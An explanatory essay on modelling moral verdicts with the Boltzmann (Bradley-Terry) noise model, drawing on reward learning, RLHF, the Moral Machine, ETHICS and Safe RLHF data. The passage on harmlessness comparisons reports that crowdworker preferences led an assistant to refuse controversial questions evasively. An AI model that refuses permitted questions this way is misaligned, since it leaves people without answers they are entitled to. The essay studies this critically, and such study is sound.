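# Applying the Boltzmann noise model of human choice to moral verdicts

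## How reward learners model noisy human choices

The Boltzmann noise model is a formula for how often a person picks the better of several options. Under this model, people usually pick well, and they make fewer mistakes the more the options differ in value. Psychologists and economists developed the formula to describe choices between things like tones, goods and modes of transport. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it for systems that learn their goals from people. Such a system can also collect moral verdicts, which are people's stated judgments that an act is right, wrong or permissible, or that one act is morally better than another. Applying the formula to verdicts means treating each one as a noisy observation of moral value, which can't be observed directly. Whether this is reasonable depends largely on whether people's mistakes in moral judgment fit the formula's rather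 specific assumptions.

### Learning what people value from what they pick

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers a reward function from human behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns every outcome or course of action a number for how good it is. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that designers find it hard to write a reward function that always leads to the behaviour they want. Researchers therefore let the system infer one from evidence, which might be a demonstration of a task, a comparison between two robot paths, or even a person hitting the off switch.

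Jeon and colleagues treat human feedback, such as comparing options or switching off a robot, as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the person sees the whole set. When someone switches off a robot, the options aren't listed, but the system can still learn from the person's choice not to let the robot continue.

To use a choice as evidence, a reward learner needs the probability of that choice under each candidate reward function. Reward learners usually assume that a person picks the best option most of the time but sometimes errs. If they assumed that people never err, each choice would rule out every reward function under which another option was better, so a single mistake would rule out the true one.

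### The formula

Under the Boltzmann likelihood, an option's probability of being the pick is proportional to the exponential of β times its value. For an option c in a set of options:

P(c) = exp(β·V(c)) / (sum of exp(β·V(x)) over every option x in the set)

V is the value and β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how strongly value affects the choice. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The name "Boltzmann" comes from statistical mechanics, where the same expression gives the probability of a physical state from its energy. Computer scientists also call the rule softmax and 1/β the temperature.

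Most of what follows needs only two options, A and B. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β·V(A)) leaves:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(V(A) − V(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability of choosing A over B is a logistic function of β times the value gap, V(A) − V(B). This function is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero.

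| β × value gap | Probability of the better pick | Probability of an error | Odds of the better pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 55 to 1 |

The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two options' values, so adding a hundred points to both changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes the same property in the reward models behind language models. β appears only as a multiplier of the gap, so doubling all the values and halving β also leaves every probability unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful person who sees small differences from a careless one who sees large differences, which is a problem for using β as a measure of competence.

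### Two derivations

One argument for why the curve should have this shape starts from a constraint on observable behaviour that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. In *Probabilistic Choice Models*, Heckman (2023) writes this constraint, Luce's axiom, as an equality of odds. The odds of picking x over y are the same whether x and y are the only options or part of a larger set.

The formula follows in a few lines, provided that no probability is exactly zero or one. Take some option z as a yardstick and let v(x) be the odds of picking x over z. By the axiom those odds hold in any set that contains both, so the probability of x in the set is v(x) times the probability of z. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the probability of z at one divided by the sum of all the v's. Hence P(x) = v(x) / (sum of the v's). Every v is positive, so it is possible to write v(x) as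 exp(β·V(x)), and the Boltzmann likelihood appears. (For a set without z, add z, apply the result, and take z away again. The axiom guarantees that the remaining odds do not move.)

Luce's axiom lets us assign each option a positive number so that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its number. The exponential comes in at the last step, when we rewrite each number as the exponential of a score. We need a further assumption to treat these scores as measuring what is good for the person, or what is morally good.

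The axiom is testable. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it implies that they pick A over C 88% of the time, because the odds multiply. It also has a well-known weakness, which McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, illustrates with ponies and bicycles. Suppose people split evenly between a pony and a bicycle, and evenly between two bicycles that differ only in colour. The axiom then implies that when all three are offered, each gets a third of the picks. But we would expect about half the people to still pick the pony and the rest to split between the two bicycles. This objection is weaker against learners that only ever show two options at a time.

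The other derivation assumes a hidden process in which a person perceives each option's value with some random error added and picks whichever option looks best. Economists call this a random utility model. Suppose the errors are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−exp(−t)). (McFadden calls it the Weibull distribution, a name that now usually refers to a different distribution.) Let d be the gap V(A) − V(B), with β set to 1. If the error on A is t, the person picks A whenever the error on B is below t + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−t)·exp(−d)). Averaging over all values of t, and writing u for exp(−t), gives the integral of exp(−u·(1 + exp(−d))) for u from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing the errors by β replaces d with βd in this formula.

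The choice of the Gumbel is partly arbitrary for pairs. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had used normally distributed errors in 1927, and Luce printed a table showing that his model and Thurstone's give almost the same predictions for pairs. The match with Luce's axiom is exact whenever the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other distributions also have this property, but only the Gumbel still matches the axiom when people also choose among three options. Similarly, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) places the Bradley-Terry model used in current reward models within a broader family, as the special case where the score difference is logistic with a scale of one.

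McFadden remarked that one person whose values fluctuate from choice to choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different values, each of whom chooses once. Pooled moral verdicts in which 73% pick A might therefore come from people who all favour A but choose B by mistake 27% of the time, or from people who make no mistakes but disagree about which option is better.

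### What one pick tells the learner

The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer a reward function from a person's picks. Its belief in a reward function after seeing a pick is proportional to its belief beforehand times the likelihood, which is the probability of that pick under that reward function.

Suppose a robot can cross a rug or go around it, and the learner starts with equal belief in two reward functions. Under the first, going around is better, and β times the difference in reward between the two paths is 2. Under the second, crossing is better by the same amount. If the person picks the path around the rug, that choice had a probability of 88% under the first reward function and 12% under the second, so the learner's belief that going around is better rises from 50% to 88%. A second such choice raises it to 98%. If the person then picks the path across the rug, the belief falls back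 to 88%.

How far each pick moves the belief depends on β. If the learner had assumed a β of 4 instead of 2, one pick would have moved its belief to 98%. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show that setting β too high makes a learner overconfident and leads it to fit the person's mistakes, while setting it too low does less harm. They also found that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose it by rule of thumb. Exact updating is usually infeasible for large neural networks, so developers instead use the single reward function that makes the recorded picks most probable.

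All of this leans on three assumptions about error:

- Errors shrink as the value gap grows, towards zero for very large gaps. Someone who presses the wrong button one time in twenty, whatever is at stake, would violate this.
- Errors are symmetric, so that at a given gap people mistake A for the better option as often as they mistake B for it when the values are swapped. A standing preference for whichever option involves doing nothing would violate this.
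- Errors are independent, which is what allows the learner to multiply the probabilities of separate picks. A misleading phrase in the question that pushes many people the same way would violate this.

Much evidence shows that people make systematic errors outside ethics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring as examples that a noise term does not capture. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken former philosophy student and most of them judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. They are wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When β is zero or above, the formula never gives the better option less than a 50% chance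 of being chosen, so it cannot produce this result. A learner that used the formula would conclude that the majority's answer was the better one.

### From psychology to language models

The formula entered AI through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this approach in 2000. Early methods assumed that demonstrators acted optimally. According to Ghosal and colleagues, several groups with different motivations converged on the Boltzmann form from about 2007. Researchers next turned from demonstrations to comparisons, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train neural networks as reward functions.

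Developers of language models adopted that method. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, by maximizing the Bradley-Terry probability of those choices. They then train the language model to score well without changing too much from its original version. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, needs no separate reward model. It expresses the difference in reward between the two responses in terms of the language model's own probabilities and applies the same logistic formula to it, so it keeps the assumptions about error.

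Other recent work agrees that this is the default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes Bradley-Terry as the standard for reward models from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and Horter and colleagues report that developers typically hold β constant across labellers and comparisons. Criticism is also common. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) calls the model sensitive to noisy data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) classes it as a traditional method and objects that a bare preference doesn't include the labeller's reason, so a reward model may learn to favour a polite tone everywhere because labellers often happened to like polite answers. These papers are better evidence about research practice than about the methods that commercial laboratories keep private.

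One exception is group relative policy optimization, a newer training algorithm that has done well on reasoning tasks and, as Zeng and colleagues note, does not require an estimated reward model. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so nobody has to model a human judge. This approach seems much less available for ethics, where no such checker exists.

Researchers have already fitted the formula to moral decisions. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about 12.5 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online game about which pedestrians an autonomous car should spare. They gave each side of the road a value, the sum of the utilities of the characters on it plus terms for illegal crossing and for making the car swerve, and entered the two values into the Boltzmann likelihood. The model predicted 76.3% of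 the decisions held back for testing, against 77.4% for a neural network. This is weak evidence about the noise, because accuracy measures only how often people saved the side the model favoured. Some predicted probabilities were far off. When a pregnant woman crossing illegally was set against a cat crossing legally, the model put the chance of saving the woman at 41%, but 78% of people saved her. To correct such errors, Agrawal and colleagues added terms to the values without changing the noise formula, which raised accuracy to 77.1%.

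They describe the task as a choice in which people decided whether the car stays on course or swerves, but they call the data human moral judgment. Someone who says "swerving there was wrong" is giving a moral verdict, not choosing between two options on a screen. For a verdict, it is not obvious which two values the formula should compare, or that the person errs the way a chooser does.

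## Writing the likelihood for a moral verdict

A moral verdict could be modeled as a choice between two acts, between an act and a minimum standard, or between two things the person might say. The formula looks much the same in each case, but the verdict carries different information about moral value.

### Comparing two acts

Suppose a person reads about two acts and says that A is worse than B. The simplest likelihood takes the two acts as the options and applies the Bradley-Terry model to their moral values:

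P("A is worse than B") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(V(B) − V(A))))

The gap is V(B) − V(A) because the person names the worse act rather than the better one. With two options, the rest of the choice formula stays the same. If breaking a promise is 2 units worse than arriving late for dinner, and β is 1, people call breaking the promise worse 88% of the time.

This treats a statement as a choice. The learner proceeds as though the person had picked B over A, even though the person isn't going to do either and both may already have happened.

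Comparisons also can't show whether an act is permissible. They depend only on differences in value, so even a perfect ranking of acts is compatible with all or none of them being wrong. A system that learned only from comparisons could learn that theft is worse than lateness and still have no evidence that theft is wrong.

### Calling one act wrong

A verdict on a single act needs a threshold of permissibility, τ. Acts with values below τ are wrong, and acts with values above it are permissible:

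P("wrong") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(τ − V(A))))

Under the model, the probability that a person calls an act wrong is 50% if the act is exactly at the threshold. At β = 1, the probability is 88% for an act 2 units below the threshold.

This is still the Bradley-Terry model with two options, the act itself and an imaginary act that is only just permissible. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses this device to train language models on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. It treats the label "unsafe" as a judgment that the real response is more harmful than a virtual response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

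The threshold τ depends on one's moral theory. On a strict form of consequentialism, an act is wrong whenever the agent could have done something better, so τ is the value of the best available option and changes from case to case. Most people set a lower threshold. They think it is permissible to give a tenth of one's income to charity even if giving a fifth would do more good.

People may also differ in their thresholds. A strict judge and a lenient one can agree about how bad every act is and still give different verdicts on many acts. In the data, a habit of saying "wrong" when in doubt looks the same as a strict threshold, because a bias term of 1 in favour of "wrong" has the same effect as raising the threshold by 1.

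Many psychologists ask for ratings instead, for example from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely fine). The usual model for these is the ordinal logit, which has six thresholds, τ₁ to τ₆, between the seven ratings:

P(rating of k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(τₖ − V(A))))

The probability of a 4 is the probability of "4 or lower" minus the probability of "3 or lower". If the thresholds are one unit apart and the act lies in the exact middle of the scale, people give it a 4 about 24% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 4.

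The seven ratings are bands of perceived value, rather than options with values of their own. The model assumes that a person perceives the act's value with a single random error and reports the band in which that impression falls. Ratings can therefore show how far an act is from the threshold, provided people use the scale in the same way. If someone avoids the ends of the scale, a modeller who assumes equal spacing will wrongly infer that they have mild views.

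### The verdict as an act

Saying "that was wrong" is also an act, so the options could be the things the person might have said. In Jeon and colleagues' general method for this kind of feedback, the modeller lists the responses the person could have given and specifies a grounding function, which maps each response to robot behaviour that has a reward. For example, the instruction "Do not go over the water" is mapped to the paths that comply with it, and the model uses the reward of those paths.

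Jeon and colleagues' treatment of reward and punishment is the closest to a moral verdict. A person responds to a robot's behaviour with +1 or −1. Citing evidence that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, Jeon and colleagues map +1 to what the robot did and −1 to what the person expected it to do. The probability of −1 is then a logistic function of β times the amount by which the expected behaviour's reward exceeds the actual behaviour's reward. If we replace −1 with "wrong", this is the threshold model again, with τ equal to the value of the behaviour the person expected. Someone who expected worse could therefore approve of an act that others condemn.

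Grounding makes good sense for an off switch, because pressing it changes what the robot does. But calling a past theft wrong doesn't undo the theft. It may be more realistic to suppose that people choose their words for reasons that apply to words, such as wanting to say what is true. Suppose a correct report is worth r to the person and an incorrect one is worth nothing. If the act is in fact wrong, then:

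P("wrong") = exp(β·r) / (exp(β·r) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·r))

The moral value of the act no longer appears in the formula. The reward is for a correct report, and it is the same whether the act was a massacre or a petty theft. The table compares this formula with the threshold model, with β and r both set to 1.

| Distance of the act from the threshold | Correct verdicts, threshold model | Correct verdicts, fixed reward for a correct report |
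|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The meaning of β changes too. Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule by imagining a person who settles for an average reward within some margin of the best available. A larger margin means a lower β. If the reward is for correct reports, a low β means that the person tolerates many inaccurate reports, not necessarily that they care little about how people behave.

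There are two ways to bring the act's value back in. One is to let r grow with the distance between that value and the threshold, on the grounds that it matters more to judge a massacre correctly than a petty theft. If r equals that distance, the formula becomes the threshold model again. Letting r grow this way seems plausible for a juror, whose verdict has consequences, but less plausible for someone paid a flat fee to answer twenty questions online. The other way is to assume that people perceive the act's value with some error before they report it. They then rarely misjudge extreme cases, whatever the reward for reporting them, because those cases are easier to see.

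People may also have goals other than being correct, such as looking decent or pleasing the researcher. What a report implies also depends on which other words were available. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, rather than "Do not go into the water". Similarly, someone who calls an act "rude" when they could have called it "monstrous" suggests that it isn't monstrous. To infer this, a learner must know which words the person considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the options wrongly can lead to worse inferences. A questionnaire with two buttons mostly avoids this problem.

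### What ten verdicts are worth

Suppose a learner starts with equal belief in two hypotheses, that act A is morally better than act B by 1 unit and that it is worse by 1 unit. Ten people compare the acts, and eight say that A is better.

Under the comparison model, a verdict for A is e^β times as probable when A is better as when A is worse. Each verdict for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β, and each verdict for B divides them by e^β. Eight verdicts for A and two for B multiply the odds by e^(6β). At β = 1 this is e^6, or about 400 to 1 that A is better. At β = 2 it is e^12, or about 163,000 to 1. The verdicts are the same in both cases, and only the learner's assumption about how reliable people are differs. Both figures assume independent errors.

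Only the margin of six affects the odds. If 503 out of 1,000 people favoured A, the odds would again be 400 to 1 at β = 1, even though a gap of 1 should have produced about 731 verdicts for A. A learner with only these two hypotheses can't conclude that neither fits.

If the learner also considers larger gaps, its conclusions depend on whether the model assigns values to the acts or to the reports. Under the comparison model, two dissenters out of ten are good evidence against a large gap. At β = 1, the ten verdicts favour a gap of 1 over a gap of 5 by about 140 to 1. If people instead earn a fixed reward for correct reports, the learner can still conclude from the verdicts that A is better, but not by how much.

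### Models fitted to the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine shows visitors two possible outcomes of a brake failure below the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and they click on one. Visitors are asked for a verdict, since the question is about what a car should do and not what they would do at the wheel. The click is a comparison between two acts, so the comparison model is the natural one to use. It does not show whether the visitor thinks the other outcome would be wrong, and a visitor who thinks both are permissible still has to pick one.

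*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each outcome by abstract features of the characters in it, such as being old, female or a doctor. The outcome's value is a weighted sum of these features. The probability of swerving is a logistic function of the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course. The weights absorb β, so large weights could reflect either strong moral views or careful answering.

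A session has only 13 scenarios, too few to determine so many weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical prior, in which each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the average of their group, such as a country. They estimate that average from everyone's answers. The distribution also includes correlations between weights, so if people who prioritize infants also tend to prioritize pregnant women, evidence about one weight is evidence about the other. Because each person has their own weights, some dissent can be explained by different values rather than error.

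To test the model, Kim and colleagues took samples of between 4 and 128 respondents, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Accuracy rose as they added respondents. The full model did better than a version in which everyone shared the same weights, and better than one with individual weights but no group. They plot the accuracies but don't state them, so it's hard to compare the model with others. They also looked at response times, which bear on whether errors shrink as the value gap grows.

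In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths extended their earlier analysis to 15.2 million decisions about which group of pedestrians to save. They gave everyone the same weights.

| What the model used | Decisions predicted |
|---|---|
| Only whether the car had to swerve and whether the pedestrians were crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Only the characters | 71.9% |
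| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, plus features such as "humans against animals" and their interactions | 76.8% |
| A neural network | 76.8% |
| The majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last figure is slightly too high, because Agrawal and colleagues calculated each majority from the same decisions they were predicting. Even so, about one decision in five went against the majority. No model that gives everyone the same values can predict those decisions from the dilemma alone, and the figure doesn't show how many of them were mistakes.

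Some of a model's failures come from the values it assigns rather than from noise. If a group's value is the sum of its members' values, adding an adult to both sides should make no difference. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment. Some participants chose whether to save a child or an old person, and others faced the same choice with an extra adult on each side. When the young side was crossing illegally, the extra adult made people less willing to save it, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons where the researchers had predicted one. This is probably because people excuse children for crossing illegally, but not when an adult is with them. A model with additive values would have to treat this pattern as error.

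The data also contain noise that the formula can't describe. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people. Agrawal and colleagues reasonably regard the 99.4% result as noise and don't adjust their model to fit it. But if each participant independently had even a 25% chance of choosing to save the animals, that result would be practically impossible. Most of these answers must have had a common cause, perhaps a single visitor or a script that answered many times.

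### The ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing language models on ethics. Its utilitarianism task applies the Bradley-Terry model directly. Workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant a typical American would consider them for the person in the scenario. Other workers then re-ranked the scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those with substantial disagreement.

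Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models to assign each scenario a utility U by minimizing −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ is the logistic function and s₁ is the more pleasant scenario. This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability with β set to 1. The best model correctly ordered 81.9% of ordinary test pairs and 67.4% of a harder set that the researchers had filtered to remove superficial cues. Guessing would give 50%. These were models from 2020, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

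The workers in this task judged how pleasant each scenario was for the person in it, which is neither a moral verdict nor a choice. In one pair, you learn that you have cancer on your birthday or on your wedding day, and neither scenario contains an act that could be right or wrong. Using U to measure moral value would require assuming that pleasure is what matters morally, and even then U would cover only one person's pleasure. Hendrycks and colleagues also applied a trained model to a trolley problem, where it assigned a higher utility to diverting the train, which saves three people but kills one. They describe this as consistent with utilitarianism. But the model had learned how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it, so the result might only reflect that a bystander would feel better after saving three people.

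Discarding the disputed pairs also removed much of the evidence about the size of the gaps. Bradley-Terry estimates of a gap are based on how often people disagree about which option is better. If everyone agrees, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the fitted gap depends on details such as when training stops. Some of the fitted utilities were strange. One model gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2 and winning $101,101 a utility of 11.5. Under Bradley-Terry, that gap implies that people would judge the smaller prize more pleasant 98% of the time.

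The commonsense morality task in ETHICS uses moral verdicts. A language model has to predict whether a narrator clearly should not have done what they describe. Workers wrote the short scenarios in pairs, with the narrator doing something clearly wrong in one but not the other. The longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. One model had the highest accuracy on the ordinary test, 90.4%, and another had the highest on the hard test, 66.0%.

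In the threshold model, this procedure keeps acts far from τ and removes those close to it. Hendrycks and colleagues separately collected about 1,000 contentious cases, on which Reddit users had split. A language model that had learned moral value on a single scale should be unsure about these. The three models they tested were less certain about a contentious case than about a clear one only 56% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. This may be because the models had learned only from clear cases.

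*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) provides some evidence that the difference between comparisons and single verdicts matters in practice. It reports how models performed on ETHICS when trained on comparisons and when trained to imitate the correct answers. Training on comparisons worked significantly better for ranking scenarios by pleasantness, but the two methods performed about equally on tasks with yes-or-no labels. One explanation is that comparisons help mainly when the quality being judged comes in degrees.

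### Harmlessness comparisons in language-model training

Developers of language models collect large numbers of judgments about which of two responses is more harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. Workers talked to a language model and tried to provoke harmful responses. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, which the instructions equated with the worse one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the same procedure and uses the picks to train a model that scores more harmful responses lower.

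These picks are comparative verdicts in form, since the workers stated which response was worse, not which one they would rather receive. But they judged harmfulness, which is narrower than moral value, and Bai and colleagues deliberately let them decide what counted as harmful. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), workers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. An evasive answer may well be less harmful than the alternative without being better overall.

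Each pick also determined how the conversation continued, so a worker trying to provoke the model had a reason to choose the response more useful for the next attempt, even if the other was slightly more harmful. Part of the reward comes from the act of picking, as it does when people value a report for its effects.

Workers' choices of the less harmful of two responses don't show whether either was acceptable. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the responses that Anthropic's workers had preferred as less harmful. They classed 43.7% of them as harmful, and concluded that workers had preferred these only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, for example by repeating the question. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful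 in only 11.8%. The exact percentages depend on the researchers' judgment, but it seems clear that the responses workers preferred as less harmful were often still harmful.

Dai and colleagues address this by collecting both kinds of judgment. Their workers first labelled each response as safe (posing no risk in any of 14 categories) or unsafe, then ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness. Dai and colleagues train a cost model, which assigns higher numbers to more harmful responses, on the sum of the Bradley-Terry term for the rankings and the threshold term for the labels, with the threshold at a cost of zero. The labels are needed to show where zero is, because the rankings provide evidence only about gaps between costs. Both terms use the same β, so the method assumes, with no obvious justification, that people are equally reliable at ranking two responses and at labelling one.

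*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that this cost model can score a harmless response as unsafe because it was paired with an even safer one, and gives examples of safe responses that the model scored as unsafe. The formula doesn't require this result, since costs of −5 and −1 rank two safe responses correctly and leave both below zero. The problem arises when a network can't fit all the data at once. Comparisons can then outweigh labels because there are more of them. Nine responses to one prompt yield 36 pairs but only nine labels.

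These data also make it hard to judge how noisy the verdicts are. Bai and colleagues let workers rate the strength of each preference and excluded the comparisons with the weakest preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, small gaps in value produce the most errors, so this exclusion probably makes the remaining judgments look more reliable. Bai and colleagues also checked whether their model's scores predicted how often workers would prefer one response to another. The predictions followed the logistic curve very closely for a model trained on helpfulness alone, and were slightly under-confident for one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. This result is a useful check on the scores, but only weak evidence that people perceive moral value with logistic noise, because training had adjusted the scores to fit that same curve.

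Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample that Bai and colleagues suspected was unrepresentative. If both groups erred independently at the same rate, and every pair had the same gap, each group would have picked the better response about 75% of the time, and β times the gap would be about 1.1. But the workers had no shared definition of harm, so some of the disagreement may have been about what "harmful" means.

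## What the noise in a moral verdict could be

The Boltzmann likelihood gives the probability of a mistaken verdict but not the cause of the mistake. Someone who calls a permissible act wrong may have misperceived how bad it is, stopped thinking too early, clicked the wrong button, or drawn the best conclusion available from poor evidence. These causes produce different patterns in the data, and not every kind of error becomes less likely as the value gap grows.

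### Four sources of noise

The formula best fits noisy perception, in which a person judges an act by an impression of its value that contains random error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the person misclassifies 46% of acts that lie 0.1 units from the threshold, 16% of acts 1 unit away and about 0.1% of acts 3 units away. The error is different each time a person considers a case, so people should sometimes change their verdicts on close cases and almost never on extreme ones.

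This idea comes from research on the senses, where an experimenter can weigh an object and check whether people's impressions of its weight centre on the true value. Nobody can measure moral value this way. If everyone's impression of some kind of act is 2 units too harsh, the fitted value will be 2 units too low and the model will fit the verdicts just as well. The size of the error may also depend on effort. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, a neuroscience paper, models perception as a noisy signal that a person can make more precise with effort, and assumes that people stop when more precision is no longer worth it.

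Limited reasoning produces another kind of error. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) defines the true value of a course of action as the welfare it produces for everyone it affects, added up over all future time with later welfare discounted. A limited judge lumps some of those people together and looks only a certain distance ahead. Suppose a policy raises welfare by 5 this year and lowers it by 2 in each of the next four years. Without discounting, its true value is −3, but a judge who considers only the first two years sees +3 and approves every time. Making the losses after the second year larger widens the value gap but doesn't make the mistake any less likely, because the judge never looks at them.

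A lapse is a response that doesn't depend on the values of the options, perhaps because the person wasn't reading. If people lapse on 10% of cases and then pick one of two buttons at random, they give the wrong answer at least 5% of the time, however large the gap between the values.

A person can also give a mistaken verdict without making a slip. Suppose someone judges twenty cases, and in each the evidence makes it 80% likely that the act was wrong. Their best policy is to answer "wrong" every time, which should be right in about sixteen cases. Answering "wrong" in a random 80% of the cases would be right only 68% of the time on average. The four or so mistaken verdicts under the best policy are still honest reports of the likelier answer, so paying the person to concentrate wouldn't change them. A two-option questionnaire doesn't record this uncertainty, though a confidence rating might.

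| Source | Do errors shrink as the value gap grows? | The same case shown again | More time or attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy perception | Yes | Verdict may change if the case is close | Helps if it sharpens the impression |
| Limited reasoning | Not if the judge overlooks what makes the gap large | Usually the same verdict | Helps if the judge looks further |
| Lapse | No | Error usually disappears | Helps |
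| Honest uncertainty | Only if larger gaps come with better evidence | Same verdict | Helps only if it brings new evidence |

A set of answers rarely shows where the noise came from. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, consider a trolley problem about choice, in which people say whether they would divert a runaway train from five workers towards one. If answers split evenly, psychologists usually infer that half the participants weighed consequences and half followed a rule against killing. But everyone might have answered at random, or reasoned in the same way and made mistakes half the time. Quinlan and Cohen point out that the usual inference requires both kinds of reasoning to work without error. More elaborate statistical models share this assumption. When someone who favours saving the most lives gives the other answer, these models treat the person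 as not having reasoned about consequences on that occasion, and never as having reasoned about them badly.

### β as the price of deliberation

The best-developed account of where β comes from is based on limited reasoning. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, note that a perfectly rational person would pick the best option but would need effort to find it. They propose that people balance expected utility against the effort of processing information.

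In their model a person begins with default probabilities Q, which describe how they would respond without thinking. Thinking changes these to P. The person picks the P that maximizes:

(sum of P(x)·V(x)) − (1/β)·(sum of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)))

The left-hand sum is the average value of the response. The right-hand sum, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far thinking has moved the person from the default, and 1/β is the price per unit of movement. To find the best P, we set the derivative with respect to each P(x) to zero while keeping the total probability at one. This makes log(P(x)/Q(x)) equal to β·V(x) plus a constant, and therefore:

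P(x) = Q(x)·exp(β·V(x)) / (sum of Q(y)·exp(β·V(y)) over every option y)

When the default gives all options equal probability, Q cancels, leaving the ordinary Boltzmann likelihood. *A Maximum Entropy Model of Bounded Rational Decision-Making* also describes it as a special case of Ortega and Braun's formula.

On this account β is an exchange rate between information and utility, as *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) puts it. Starting from an even default between two options, a person needs about 0.47 bits of information to pick the better one 88% of the time and 0.87 bits to do so 98% of the time. Someone who finds thinking easier will use more information. In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013), a person with an infinite β ignores the effort of thinking and always picks the best option, while a person with a β near zero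 keeps to the default. A β of zero therefore means random answers only if the default is random.

For moral verdicts, the default probably isn't random. With two options, the formula makes the log-odds of A equal to log(Q(A)/Q(B)) + β·(V(A) − V(B)), so the default acts as a bias term. Suppose that, without thinking, someone calls unfamiliar acts "wrong" 80% of the time, and they then consider an act that is actually 1 unit above the threshold. At β = 1, thinking reduces the odds of "wrong" from 4 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, so they still call the act wrong about 60% of the time. The ordinary formula would never predict that most people misjudge a case.

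The account also assumes that people gain something by thinking harder. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* reports that people's choices between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones became less random as the sums grew, as expected if people think harder when more is at stake. But a flat fee for filling in a questionnaire gives people no such reason to think harder about graver acts.

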